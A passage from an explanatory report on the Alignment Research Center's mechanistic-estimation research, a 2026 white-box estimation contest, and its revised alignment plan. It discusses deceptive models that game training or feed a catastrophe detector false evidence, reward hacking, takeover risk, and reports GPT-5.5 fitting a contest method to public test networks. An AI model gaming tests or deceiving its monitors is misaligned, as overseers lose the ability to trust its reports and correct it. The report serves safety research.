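A target error between two rows requires the higher order, so the guaranteed advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a target squared error of ε², the plain version takes time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling. The factorized version takes O(n/ε²), which is n times faster, provided ε² is O(1/n²).

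The theorem applies as the width grows while the number of hidden layers stays fixed. It assumes independent Gaussian weights and inputs, and a target error that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. It also assumes the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended. The error is averaged over random weights, so a few networks could have much larger errors.

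The constants depend on the depth, and the theorem doesn't specify how wide a network must be before the algorithm outperforms sampling, so that width had to be found by experiment.

### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, using five random seeds for each setting. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages.

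At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the factorized versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a kind of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

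The algorithm did badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse. When it tracked fourth-order cumulants at width 256, it began to do worse than sampling at eight hidden layers, an early sign that it does poorly on deep networks.

Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. For these, the algorithm finds the average output of a single neuron by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points. Wu and colleagues admitted that this is arguably not mechanistic, and left the question for later.

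Counting operations also makes the method look better than it currently is in practice. On actual hardware, it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers but did worse in general, and ARC acknowledges that it often takes longer than sampling. Most of the running time goes to a small fraction of the operations, which the researchers implemented inefficiently. The published counts also leave out redundant work that better software would avoid. Both look like ordinary engineering problems.

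### Rare events in random networks

To test the algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, counting the threshold layer. They used 205 random seeds and grouped the results by true probability.

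The factorized third-order version used about as many operations as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than always guessing 0 once the probability drops below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, about 2 in a million. It remained better than every alternative tested until the probability fell to around 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700.

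Third-order cumulants matter much more here than for an average. If the input to the threshold is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, it exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. A third cumulant of only 0.1 adds about 0.059 percentage points, an increase of more than 40%. In the experiment, methods that fitted a Gaussian to the threshold's input were less accurate for this reason. Estimating the third cumulant from samples helped, but calculating it from the weights worked better.

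The same correction can also produce an impossible estimate. If the third cumulant is −0.3 and the algorithm applies only the third-order correction, the estimated probability is about −0.04%. Christiano and colleagues identified this kind of failure in 2022, when they found that cumulant propagation satisfied all of their proposed properties except respect for proofs. The failure can still occur in the 2026 work, which replaces the old requirement with a small average error. An estimator can achieve this even if it occasionally returns an impossible answer.

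The result is more encouraging than ARC's 2024 experiment on language models, but the new experiment did not test importance sampling, the kind of method that did best in 2024. When probabilities were small enough, no method tested did much better than guessing 0. A probability of 2 in 100 million is also far larger than the 10⁻¹⁸ in ARC's example of a catastrophe that requires three unlikely conditions.

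### Training on the estimate

Because the estimate is a smooth function of the weights, gradient descent can use it to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a small student network this way to imitate a random teacher.

Both networks had 16 inputs, 16 outputs and four hidden layers. The researchers treated the two as a single network that receives two copies of the same input. The algorithm could then track the covariance between a teacher output A and the matching student output B, and calculate their average squared difference as

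E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

They trained the student for 256 steps on this estimate, using cumulants up to the second order. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way on 36 random inputs per step, which takes a similar number of operations.

Wu and colleagues suggested that ordinary training's slight advantage may come partly from how errors accumulate. Sampling error is random, so it partly cancels over many steps. The mechanistic estimate has no random error, but it may be wrong in the same direction at every step, and these errors could add up over a long training run even if each estimate is more accurate than sampling. The experiment shows that training on such an estimate is possible, but it includes no rare event, so it doesn't test whether such training makes rare failures less likely.

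### Products of random functions

In companion work, the Alignment Research Center generalized its half-space method to other averages of the form

E[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x)],

where c₁, …, c_k are random and the average is over x. As in the half-space problem, the method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, much as cumulant propagation does after each layer. The distribution of the remaining factors is known in advance, so the method can keep the features of the partial product that are most likely to affect the final average.

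One application is estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has, where the formula is made up of many three-part conditions that must all hold. For this problem, the method matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

Permanents gave mixed results. If every entry of the table is randomly +1 or −1, beating sampling is trivial. The permanent of a 10 × 10 table is a sum of 3,628,800 products, each +1 or −1, and no two are correlated. Their average is typically within about 0.0005 of zero, so answering 0 is as accurate as sampling 3.6 million products. If the entries are 0 or 1, the products are correlated, and ARC's method still falls short of sampling.

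These problems are useful to ARC mainly as practice in deciding what information an estimator can safely discard. The methods could also interest people who study counting problems, but they rely on the random factors being highly symmetric, which limits their use on practical problems.

### Random networks as the base case

ARC draws an analogy with a proof by induction. The claim to prove is that after any number of training steps, there is advice that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling. In the base case, before the first step, the network is random and the estimator needs no advice. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each gradient step. If the algorithm worked every time, the advice would still be good enough at the end of training, when the model might be dangerous.

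ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case. One difficulty is that an estimate, unlike a proof, has some error, which can grow a lot over training even if each update almost preserves the estimate's accuracy. If each training step made the error 0.001% larger, a million steps would multiply it by about 22,000.

Training can also make high-order cumulants important, as in the two-layer problem. ARC's idea is to treat trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, though it doesn't think this works quite as stated. For example, a model might first scramble its weights with a function that is hard to reverse, then use the scrambled numbers for everything else. The advice would then have to describe the scrambled numbers instead of the original weights.

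The base case is also incomplete. Wu and colleagues don't know how to match sampling when the depth grows with the width, or when estimates for a narrow network must be increasingly precise. Networks whose weights are not independent Gaussians are another open problem. The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs, because they reuse the same weights at every step and are more likely to develop interesting structure by chance.

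The result provides little evidence that mechanistic estimates could catch deceptive alignment, because the theorem doesn't cover the exceptional weights that training might find.

### Uses outside alignment

Researchers have long had other reasons to calculate how a distribution changes as it passes through a network. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, mention testing how well a network tolerates noise, making predictions from noisy data, and training Bayesian networks, whose weights are uncertain. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives exact answers even for trained networks, if they have a single hidden layer. With more layers, researchers usually treat the input to each layer as Gaussian.

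Kuang and Lin improved this approach by deriving exact formulas for the means and covariances after each layer, assuming the layer's input is Gaussian. On a Bayesian network, their results were about ten times closer to the true distribution than those of a leading method. They also gave an example where the Gaussian assumption fails. A hidden neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron fires only if it receives more than 3, so it never fires. But a Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. Tracking the third cumulant would not help, because the distribution is symmetric, so its third cumulant is 0.

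Such cases are unlikely in a wide random network, where each neuron combines many signals, but training could produce them. ARC's higher-order method is therefore most reliable on wide random networks, which few people need to analyze. The method still has some value on its own, since the theorem is complete, the code is public, and anyone who already calculates means and covariances can try adding the third order.

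The most useful next test would be on trained networks. Wu and colleagues note that other researchers used similar calculations in 2022 to train small models on data such as images of handwritten digits. Those calculations mostly didn't go beyond covariances. If adding third-order cumulants produced better models or more accurate predictions of their error rates, the method would be useful to people with no interest in heuristic arguments.

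## 2026: A public contest on deeper random networks

ARC's method for random networks gets worse as the networks get deeper, and ARC was confident that somebody could improve it. In late May 2026, it opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run jointly with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of every neuron in the last layer. The rules allowed any method, including sampling.

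In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. It also saw the contest as an experiment with AI models, because some of its core problems now had a score to improve and models were rapidly getting better at that kind of work.

### The task and the score

AIcrowd made the networks four times deeper after the warm-up (*Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026) and changed their shape again for the final round (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

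| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

In every round the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The organizers compared each estimate with an average over roughly a billion runs. The mean squared difference is the raw error, and the ranking used an adjusted score that also rewards low cost. The participant hyojun_kwon (2026), in *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation*, gives the formula as

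adjusted score = raw error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computation used and B is the budget. An early version of AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* page had 0.5 in place of 0.1. An entry with a raw error of 10⁻⁶ that uses a quarter of the budget scores 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and lower is better. Plain sampling gains nothing by using fewer runs, because half as many runs cost half as much but double the error. In Phase 1 its adjusted score was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

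An entry's adjusted score can change even when its algorithm doesn't. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) described an entry with a raw error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ and an adjusted score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. The organizers then began counting high-precision arithmetic double. According to the paper's erratum, this raised the adjusted score to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, although the estimates were as accurate as before.

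### Propagation stalls at 32 layers

AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Details come from participants' write-ups, which cover only a small share of the entrants.

In *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier* (2026), hyojun_kwon tested ARC's published algorithm at width 256. The table shows the factor by which the raw error fell when the algorithm tracked third-order cumulants as well as means and covariances.

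| Layers | Gain from the third order |
|---|---|
| 4 | 46-fold |
| 8 | 55-fold |
| 16 | 8-fold |
| 32 | 1.3-fold |

These gains are over second-order propagation, not sampling. With 32 layers, the third-order method's raw error was about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than 100 times that of plain sampling with the full budget. Fourth-order cumulants might have helped, but calculating them needed too much memory at that depth.

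ARC had not expected this to be such an obstacle. At a July meeting with contestants, it said that higher orders eventually make the estimate diverge, but that this should matter mainly for very narrow networks, about 16 wide. It still expected propagation to beat the better kinds of sampling in the long run, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). Its most promising idea was to devote more computation to the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, since deeper layers have fewer such directions.

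Other contestants reached the same limit. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the write-ups, counts five who measured it independently. One team explained in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) how it started with covariance propagation and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

### Why errors in the mean survive

The weights are scaled so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer, which also preserves errors. If a layer's estimated mean is slightly wrong, nearly all of that error reaches the next layer, which adds its own. For example, if each of 32 layers adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the final error is 0.032. If each layer halved the error it received, the total would stay below 0.002.

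Henry tested which errors matter by replacing some of the propagated statistics with their true values at every layer. The raw errors at the last layer were:

| What Henry corrected at every layer | Raw error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Means | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Covariances | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Correcting the means removed almost all of the error, but correcting only the covariances increased it, because errors in the covariances had been partly canceling errors in the means. This makes the method hard to repair one piece at a time. Henry found formulas that made each step much more accurate but made the final estimate worse. Corrections fitted to the errors that build up over a whole run reduced the raw error about eightfold, though it was still well above that of Henry's sampling entry.

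*A technique census of Phase 1* also reports a later comparison by Henry, which gave sampling only about as much computation as second-order propagation uses. At width 256 and 32 layers, the two methods were about equally accurate. Propagation kept up with sampling to greater depths in wider networks, falling behind before 24 layers at width 64 but only at 48 layers or more at width 1,024. It lost in Phase 1 because it had no good way to use the rest of the budget, while sampling could use it for more runs.

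Several contestants therefore used propagation to improve a sample. Propagation is still accurate in the middle of the network, so its mean for a middle layer can show how unrepresentative the sample is. The correction is

corrected output = sampled output − β × (sampled middle mean − propagated middle mean),

where β measures how strongly the final output depends on the middle layer. If the sampled middle mean is 0.02 too high and β is 0.5, the correction lowers the output by 0.01.

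In hyojun_kwon's tests, the reduction in sampling variance depended on the layer used. The first layer's mean was exact but of little use for estimating the final output, so the reduction was only 1.2-fold. The second-to-last layer would have given a 110-fold reduction if its true mean were known, but the propagated mean was too inaccurate by that layer. Layers 5 to 8 gave a 2.4-fold reduction. The resulting entry had an adjusted score of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, less than half that of plain sampling.

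### Carefully chosen inputs

The best published entries replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones. The networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every output. This makes it possible to average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used 66,048 fixed directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Lines from different sets always cross at the same angle, about 86 degrees, so the directions don't cluster as random ones do.

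The table compares this entry with some others from Phase 1. Team Puffi combined the fixed directions with a correction from a middle layer.

| Entry | Raw error | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Henry, propagation with fitted corrections | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain sampling, full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| hyojun_kwon, sampling corrected by propagation | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
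| skye_nygaard, fixed directions | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi, fixed directions with a correction | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ednacob, method unpublished | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The directions themselves can be improved very little. According to the census, the contestant Kellen Heraty proved that, in the limit of infinite width, no fixed set with the same number of directions can do more than about 0.02% better unless it gives some of them negative weight.

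The top of the leaderboard is harder to interpret. Two entries with far lower errors than any published method disappeared when the organizers rescored the entries in August, and nobody had explained how they worked. The new leader, ednacob, had not published a method either. hyojun_kwon thought that many of the top entries had answers fitted to the 50 public test networks. The organizers told marius_binner in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that they would award prizes based only on freshly generated networks, where such fitting should not help.

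The method is only partly mechanistic under ARC's informal rule, which forbids assuming that a network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. The argument about input length satisfies the rule because it follows from the network's structure. The rest of the method does not, because it takes the average over 66,048 directions as the average over all of them, even though those directions are not chosen at random. A network that misbehaved only in a narrow range of directions between the chosen ones would look harmless.

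One contestant made a similar objection in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026), saying that using chosen inputs is just another way of running the network many times. The contestant instead trained a propagator that never runs the network. But it learned its rules from about 500,000 other networks whose average outputs were estimated by sampling, so it isn't clearly mechanistic either.

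This distinction did not affect the ranking, but ARC set aside $30,000 of the prize money for ideas that improve understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favor mechanistic methods over heavy sampling and finely tuned constants, but allow clever sampling that relies on an interesting fact about the network's structure.

### Wider networks in Phase 2

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, explicitly to make propagation more competitive. Propagation's recovery is therefore not an independent test of ARC's prediction, although it fits the theory that propagation works better in wide networks.

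In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo described a third-order method with a raw error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ and an adjusted score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse. ARC's published algorithm would have used 3.7 times the allowed computation, so 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to fit within half the budget. 504aldo then approximated part of the fourth-order information by multiplying each layer's covariances by a single number. This halved the raw error with almost no extra computation, though nobody has explained why the approximation works.

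On September 10 the leaders had slightly lower raw errors, between 1.7 and 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, and used only about 15% of the budget. They had not published their methods, and 504aldo could not work out how they did it.

Submissions were due by October 17. One contestant wrote that the organizers would announce the winners on November 15. The scores above are provisional because no official results from the private re-evaluation of either phase were readily available by early December. AIcrowd planned a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December and a report on the results.

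### AI-written entries and the pull of the score

AI models did much of the contestants' work. Henry and hyojun_kwon each disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had proposed experiments, written the code and drafted the write-up under human direction. Claude also wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator. *A technique census of Phase 1*, written with AI help, found only one author who said that no language model had helped with the writing.

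At least four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, but one contestant suspected that the field converged on similar methods partly because everyone was asking similar models. If so, agreement between entries is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

ARC gained a lot from turning its theory into a scored problem. Within about four months, contestants measured how its method fails as networks get deeper, traced much of the failure to errors in the mean, and found a version of the third-order algorithm that needs far less compute.

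Some contestants improved their scores by reducing computation, which is useful but reveals little about how networks work. After 504aldo's raw error reached 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, later versions halved the adjusted score by using less computation, without improving accuracy. Another contestant copied the published code, changed one constant that controls how it multiplies matrices, and rose fourteen places. There were also outright shortcuts. One contestant reported that a flaw in the operation counter roughly doubled the number of samples an entry could use, and another caught GPT-5.5 fitting a method to the public test networks.

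AI models can also help with precise problems that have no leaderboard. In December, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on a stronger version of the matching sampling principle. This version said that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. ARC had found estimators that achieve this for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model, used in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, found a counterexample and proved that the speedup is not always possible. The original principle remains open.

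The contest scored only estimates of average outputs on random networks. Henry conceded that sampling had won Phase 1 but defended propagation for rare events and for models that may behave differently after release. A future round that scored estimates of outputs too rare to appear in 65,000 runs would come closer to testing his argument.

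## 2026: Anomaly detection becomes optional in the revised plan

The contest covered only random networks, the starting point of ARC's larger plan. In June 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center described the whole plan from a personal point of view. It has four steps:

1. Watch a model's training and record new structure as training adds it.
2. Turn that record into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
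3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to estimate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate.

The catastrophe may be direct, such as a coup, or indirect, such as sabotaging the training of a newer model that then attempts a coup. Anomaly detection, the first of ARC's nearer-term targets, is not one of the steps in the revised plan.

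Winer gave another reason to watch training besides the danger of obfuscated weights. During training, a model might learn that a certain compound improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, a fact no human knows. ARC wants the advice to include this fact too, so that the estimate rises if the model's plans rely on it. Some people ask whether this means training a second, honest model alongside the first. Winer thought this "very loosely correct", but expected developers to use the second model to align the first and then release the first, for economic reasons.

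### How much of the plan exists

Winer listed four necessary ingredients and one optional one. Of these, the estimators were the most advanced, though mostly for random objects. Winer thought academics could help extend them, with one working on transformers and another on Turing machines, which are idealized computers. ARC was still learning important lessons from each new kind of network, so it didn't yet have a general method.

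ARC has developed much less of the second ingredient, which turns structure into advice. Its best guess is that advice should be a form of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses need one about a million bits long, even though there is nothing to understand about them. A related measure, sophistication, ignores the random part of a string. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is typical. Both strings have low sophistication, since "all zeros" and "random" describe them well. A trained network presumably has higher sophistication. The advice would describe the network's structured part, and the estimator would treat the rest as random. Nobody can compute either measure exactly, so ARC is interested in versions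 that limit the program's running time.

ARC has no worked example of this for a trained network. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, one commenter reported using a private program to calculate the exact accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network from its weights. But the reported accuracy, 0.953019, matches the sampled figure to every digit. Sampling has random error, so a match this close suggests that the program sorted the errors in a sample instead of predicting them.

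Winer said that ARC had recently gone from having no approach to the third ingredient, real data, to having a series of bounded technical questions that it had not yet worked on. The idea is to learn the input distribution from samples and calculate the model's behavior on it mechanistically. For example, suppose inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and a model fails whenever its input exceeds 3. The failure rate is 0.135%. Counting failures among 1,000 inputs gives a typical error of 0.12 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. Using the same inputs to estimate the mean, then calculating how often the curve exceeds 3, reduces the typical error to 0.014 points. But this works only if the inputs follow a bell curve, which is hard to check at the far end, where the failures occur, because few samples fall there.

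The fourth ingredient is a mathematical function to align the model to, which scores the model's outputs or the resulting state of the world. The function may be too slow for practical use. Winer called this the most neglected part of the plan and did not expect ARC to be able to test ideas for it for years. The version Winer found most plausible is an AI that helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future judgment. The AI would have to improve the world as users would later judge it, without manipulating their judgment.

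### What the plan loses without anomaly detection

Anomaly detection, once about a third of ARC's research, was "mostly on the back burner" by June 2026. Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Winer could not begin to explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many colleagues were still optimistic.

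It makes sense to wait on anomaly detection because the 2022 procedure needs an explanation to start from, and Paul Christiano expects finding explanations to be the main bottleneck. But ARC originally studied anomaly detection partly to learn which definitions of "explanation" were wrong. ARC now uses the comparison with sampling for that purpose, and an estimator can pass that test without being able to tell a real diamond from a fake.

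Without anomaly detection, the main thing the plan loses is ARC's way of handling a model that can fool the catastrophe detector. For example, a model might cause a catastrophe on 2 inputs in 1,000. The detector recognizes the first catastrophe, but the model feeds it false evidence about the second. A perfect estimator would put the risk at 1 in 1,000, because it estimates how often the detector flags a catastrophe. Training could reduce this estimate to zero by teaching the model either to behave well on the first input or to hide that catastrophe too. The second catastrophe would remain either way. More accurate estimates would not help, but a working anomaly detector would detect that the catastrophe detector's all-clear had an unusual cause.

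According to Winer, anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The rest of the plan still addresses a model that waits for an opportunity to misbehave, as long as the detector would recognize the misbehavior, but it has no comparable way to handle a model that corrupts the evidence.

Calling anomaly detection optional also understates how much depends on it. Winer hoped it would help with the fourth ingredient by distinguishing a good world from one in which somebody has hacked the cameras to show smiling people. That ingredient is necessary, so ARC must still solve much of the same problem as part of it.

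Giving the estimator advice that contains everything the model has learned would help in some cases. For example, the estimator could predict damage to the ozone layer that would surprise human experts, but it would still miss tampering that no later investigation would detect.

Christiano has postponed the problem. ARC is first trying to explain pure computation, where every quantity has an exact definition. It plans to move on to things people can observe, and then to hidden facts with no good definition, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano hopes to define the diamond's presence as the property that causes certain regularities in the observations, but says his reasons for expecting this to work are "far from a complete story".

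### Christiano's case for ambitious theory

When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he planned to spend most of the next six months on its research. He argued that developers can penalize bad behavior they notice, but that this may just teach a model to avoid the penalty. A powerful enough model could avoid it by preventing people from noticing the problem or regaining control. A model with ambitious long-term goals might even look better aligned than today's models, because it would do whatever it took to be widely released.

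He divided most current alignment research into three groups, each of which could fail as a whole. Some researchers try to influence how models generalize from training, but very capable models may learn to game their training regardless of how it is set up. Others try to monitor and contain models, which stops working once people can't recognize a malicious action even when an AI points it out. A third group tries to detect misalignment, but detection doesn't provide a way to fix it. Because of these weaknesses, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down too early.

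If they did, he expected current research to have given people months or years to find another approach, but probably not decades. That period would be chaotic, and AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looks better than it is, so he wanted people to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

In the discussion, a commenter objected that existing methods don't align current models, so it makes little sense to ask whether they will scale. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Current systems can be misaligned without meeting that definition. He also thought it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers would apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. He acknowledged that this was one of the main arguments against working on a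 project like ARC's, since improving the use of existing methods might do more good.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in that direction. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a shift towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it urgent to monitor their activations. That need is compatible with Christiano's argument, because he presents ARC's work as a backup in case such monitoring eventually fails.

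To succeed by Christiano's definition, ARC would need an automatic and efficient way to explain trained models, including those trained on real-world data. The explanations would have to yield estimates as good as ARC is aiming for, even on questions that sampling can't answer. He gave this outcome about a 10% chance. The definition doesn't mention anomaly detection, so ARC could meet it and still be unable to tell whether the diamond is in the vault.

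### Objections to training on explanations

Another commenter asked why a model that games behavioral tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answered that a deceptive model can behave identically to a good model in training, so no score based on that behavior can separate them. He said a mechanistic estimate could penalize the deceptive model for what it would do elsewhere, because the estimate depends on how the model reaches its outputs. He added that ARC would have to check its algorithms against a model deliberately trying to get a low estimate. His answer explains why the two kinds of score differ in principle, but ARC has not yet built an estimator that can withstand such a model.

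Christiano drew a similar distinction when someone suggested that ARC was simply studying how models generalize. Most researchers in that area adjust the training process and hope that the model behaves well in new situations. ARC wants to include the model's behavior in those situations directly in the training objective. That would matter most if every competitive training method produced models that game their training.

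One commenter made the more philosophical objection that a network's weights can't determine whether its behavior is aligned. Following an instruction literally may be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person wanted and what else is at stake. The commenter accepted that explanations could help verify narrow properties, such as whether a system accessed forbidden data, but argued that somebody must still decide which properties matter. This is a strong objection to using ARC's methods to define good behavior in general, but a weaker one to a plan to prevent a coup, because people can recognize a coup as a catastrophe without a complete theory of human intentions.

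Other commenters asked whether the plan would work for models that keep learning after release, or for many agents that interact over a long time. Continued learning is awkward because the plan relies on a record of training, which would have to continue for as long as the model was in use. One commenter warned that a compressed explanation of how an AI does something could help people build a more efficient AI.

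### Progress since August and the time available

Winer's June overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog as of November 12. The next research post there was the December note on ARC's failed attempt to strengthen the matching sampling principle. The attempt matters to the plan because success might have replaced the informal word "mechanistic" with an exact test.

The test used cumulative squared error, which adds up an estimator's squared errors as its computing budget grows. Sampling's squared error is proportional to 1/N after N runs, so its total grows without limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. A slightly better estimator can have a finite total. If a mechanistic estimator with a finite total had always existed, ARC might have found mechanistic estimators by asking AI systems to search for that property. The counterexample ruled out the strongest version of this idea. Quasi-Monte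 Carlo methods also often pass the test without being mechanistic.

Hilton and colleagues considered this only a small setback for ARC's overall agenda. They were more critical of having spent about a person-year on a formal problem that AI would predictably have a good chance of solving soon. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure for using more capable AI systems. This shift fits the plan, because anomaly detection and converting structure into advice still lack the exact definitions that would let an AI work on them as ordinary mathematics problems.

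ARC may have little time to supply those definitions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. On that timetable, superintelligence could arrive before ARC has tested any answer to Winer's question of what to align a model to.

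### Which stages could be useful without the others

The full plan needs all four ingredients, but the earlier ones would still have value if a later one failed. Wu and colleagues suggest that their estimators could eventually make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss. This would be useful even without a catastrophe detector or a theory of good behavior, but the estimators would have to remain accurate as training changes the network.

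The second ingredient would add the most value. With it, developers could predict how a trained model behaves on any input distribution they can describe exactly, even if ARC never solved the problem of real data. If ARC solved that problem too, developers could also predict the failures that users encounter.

Developers could also start with an imperfect version of the fourth ingredient, such as the group of investigating language models that the Alignment Research Center suggested in 2025 as a catastrophe detector. Combined with good estimates, the group could reduce the risk of any catastrophe it can recognize. Developers would still need anomaly detection or a substitute to protect against a model that deceives the group.
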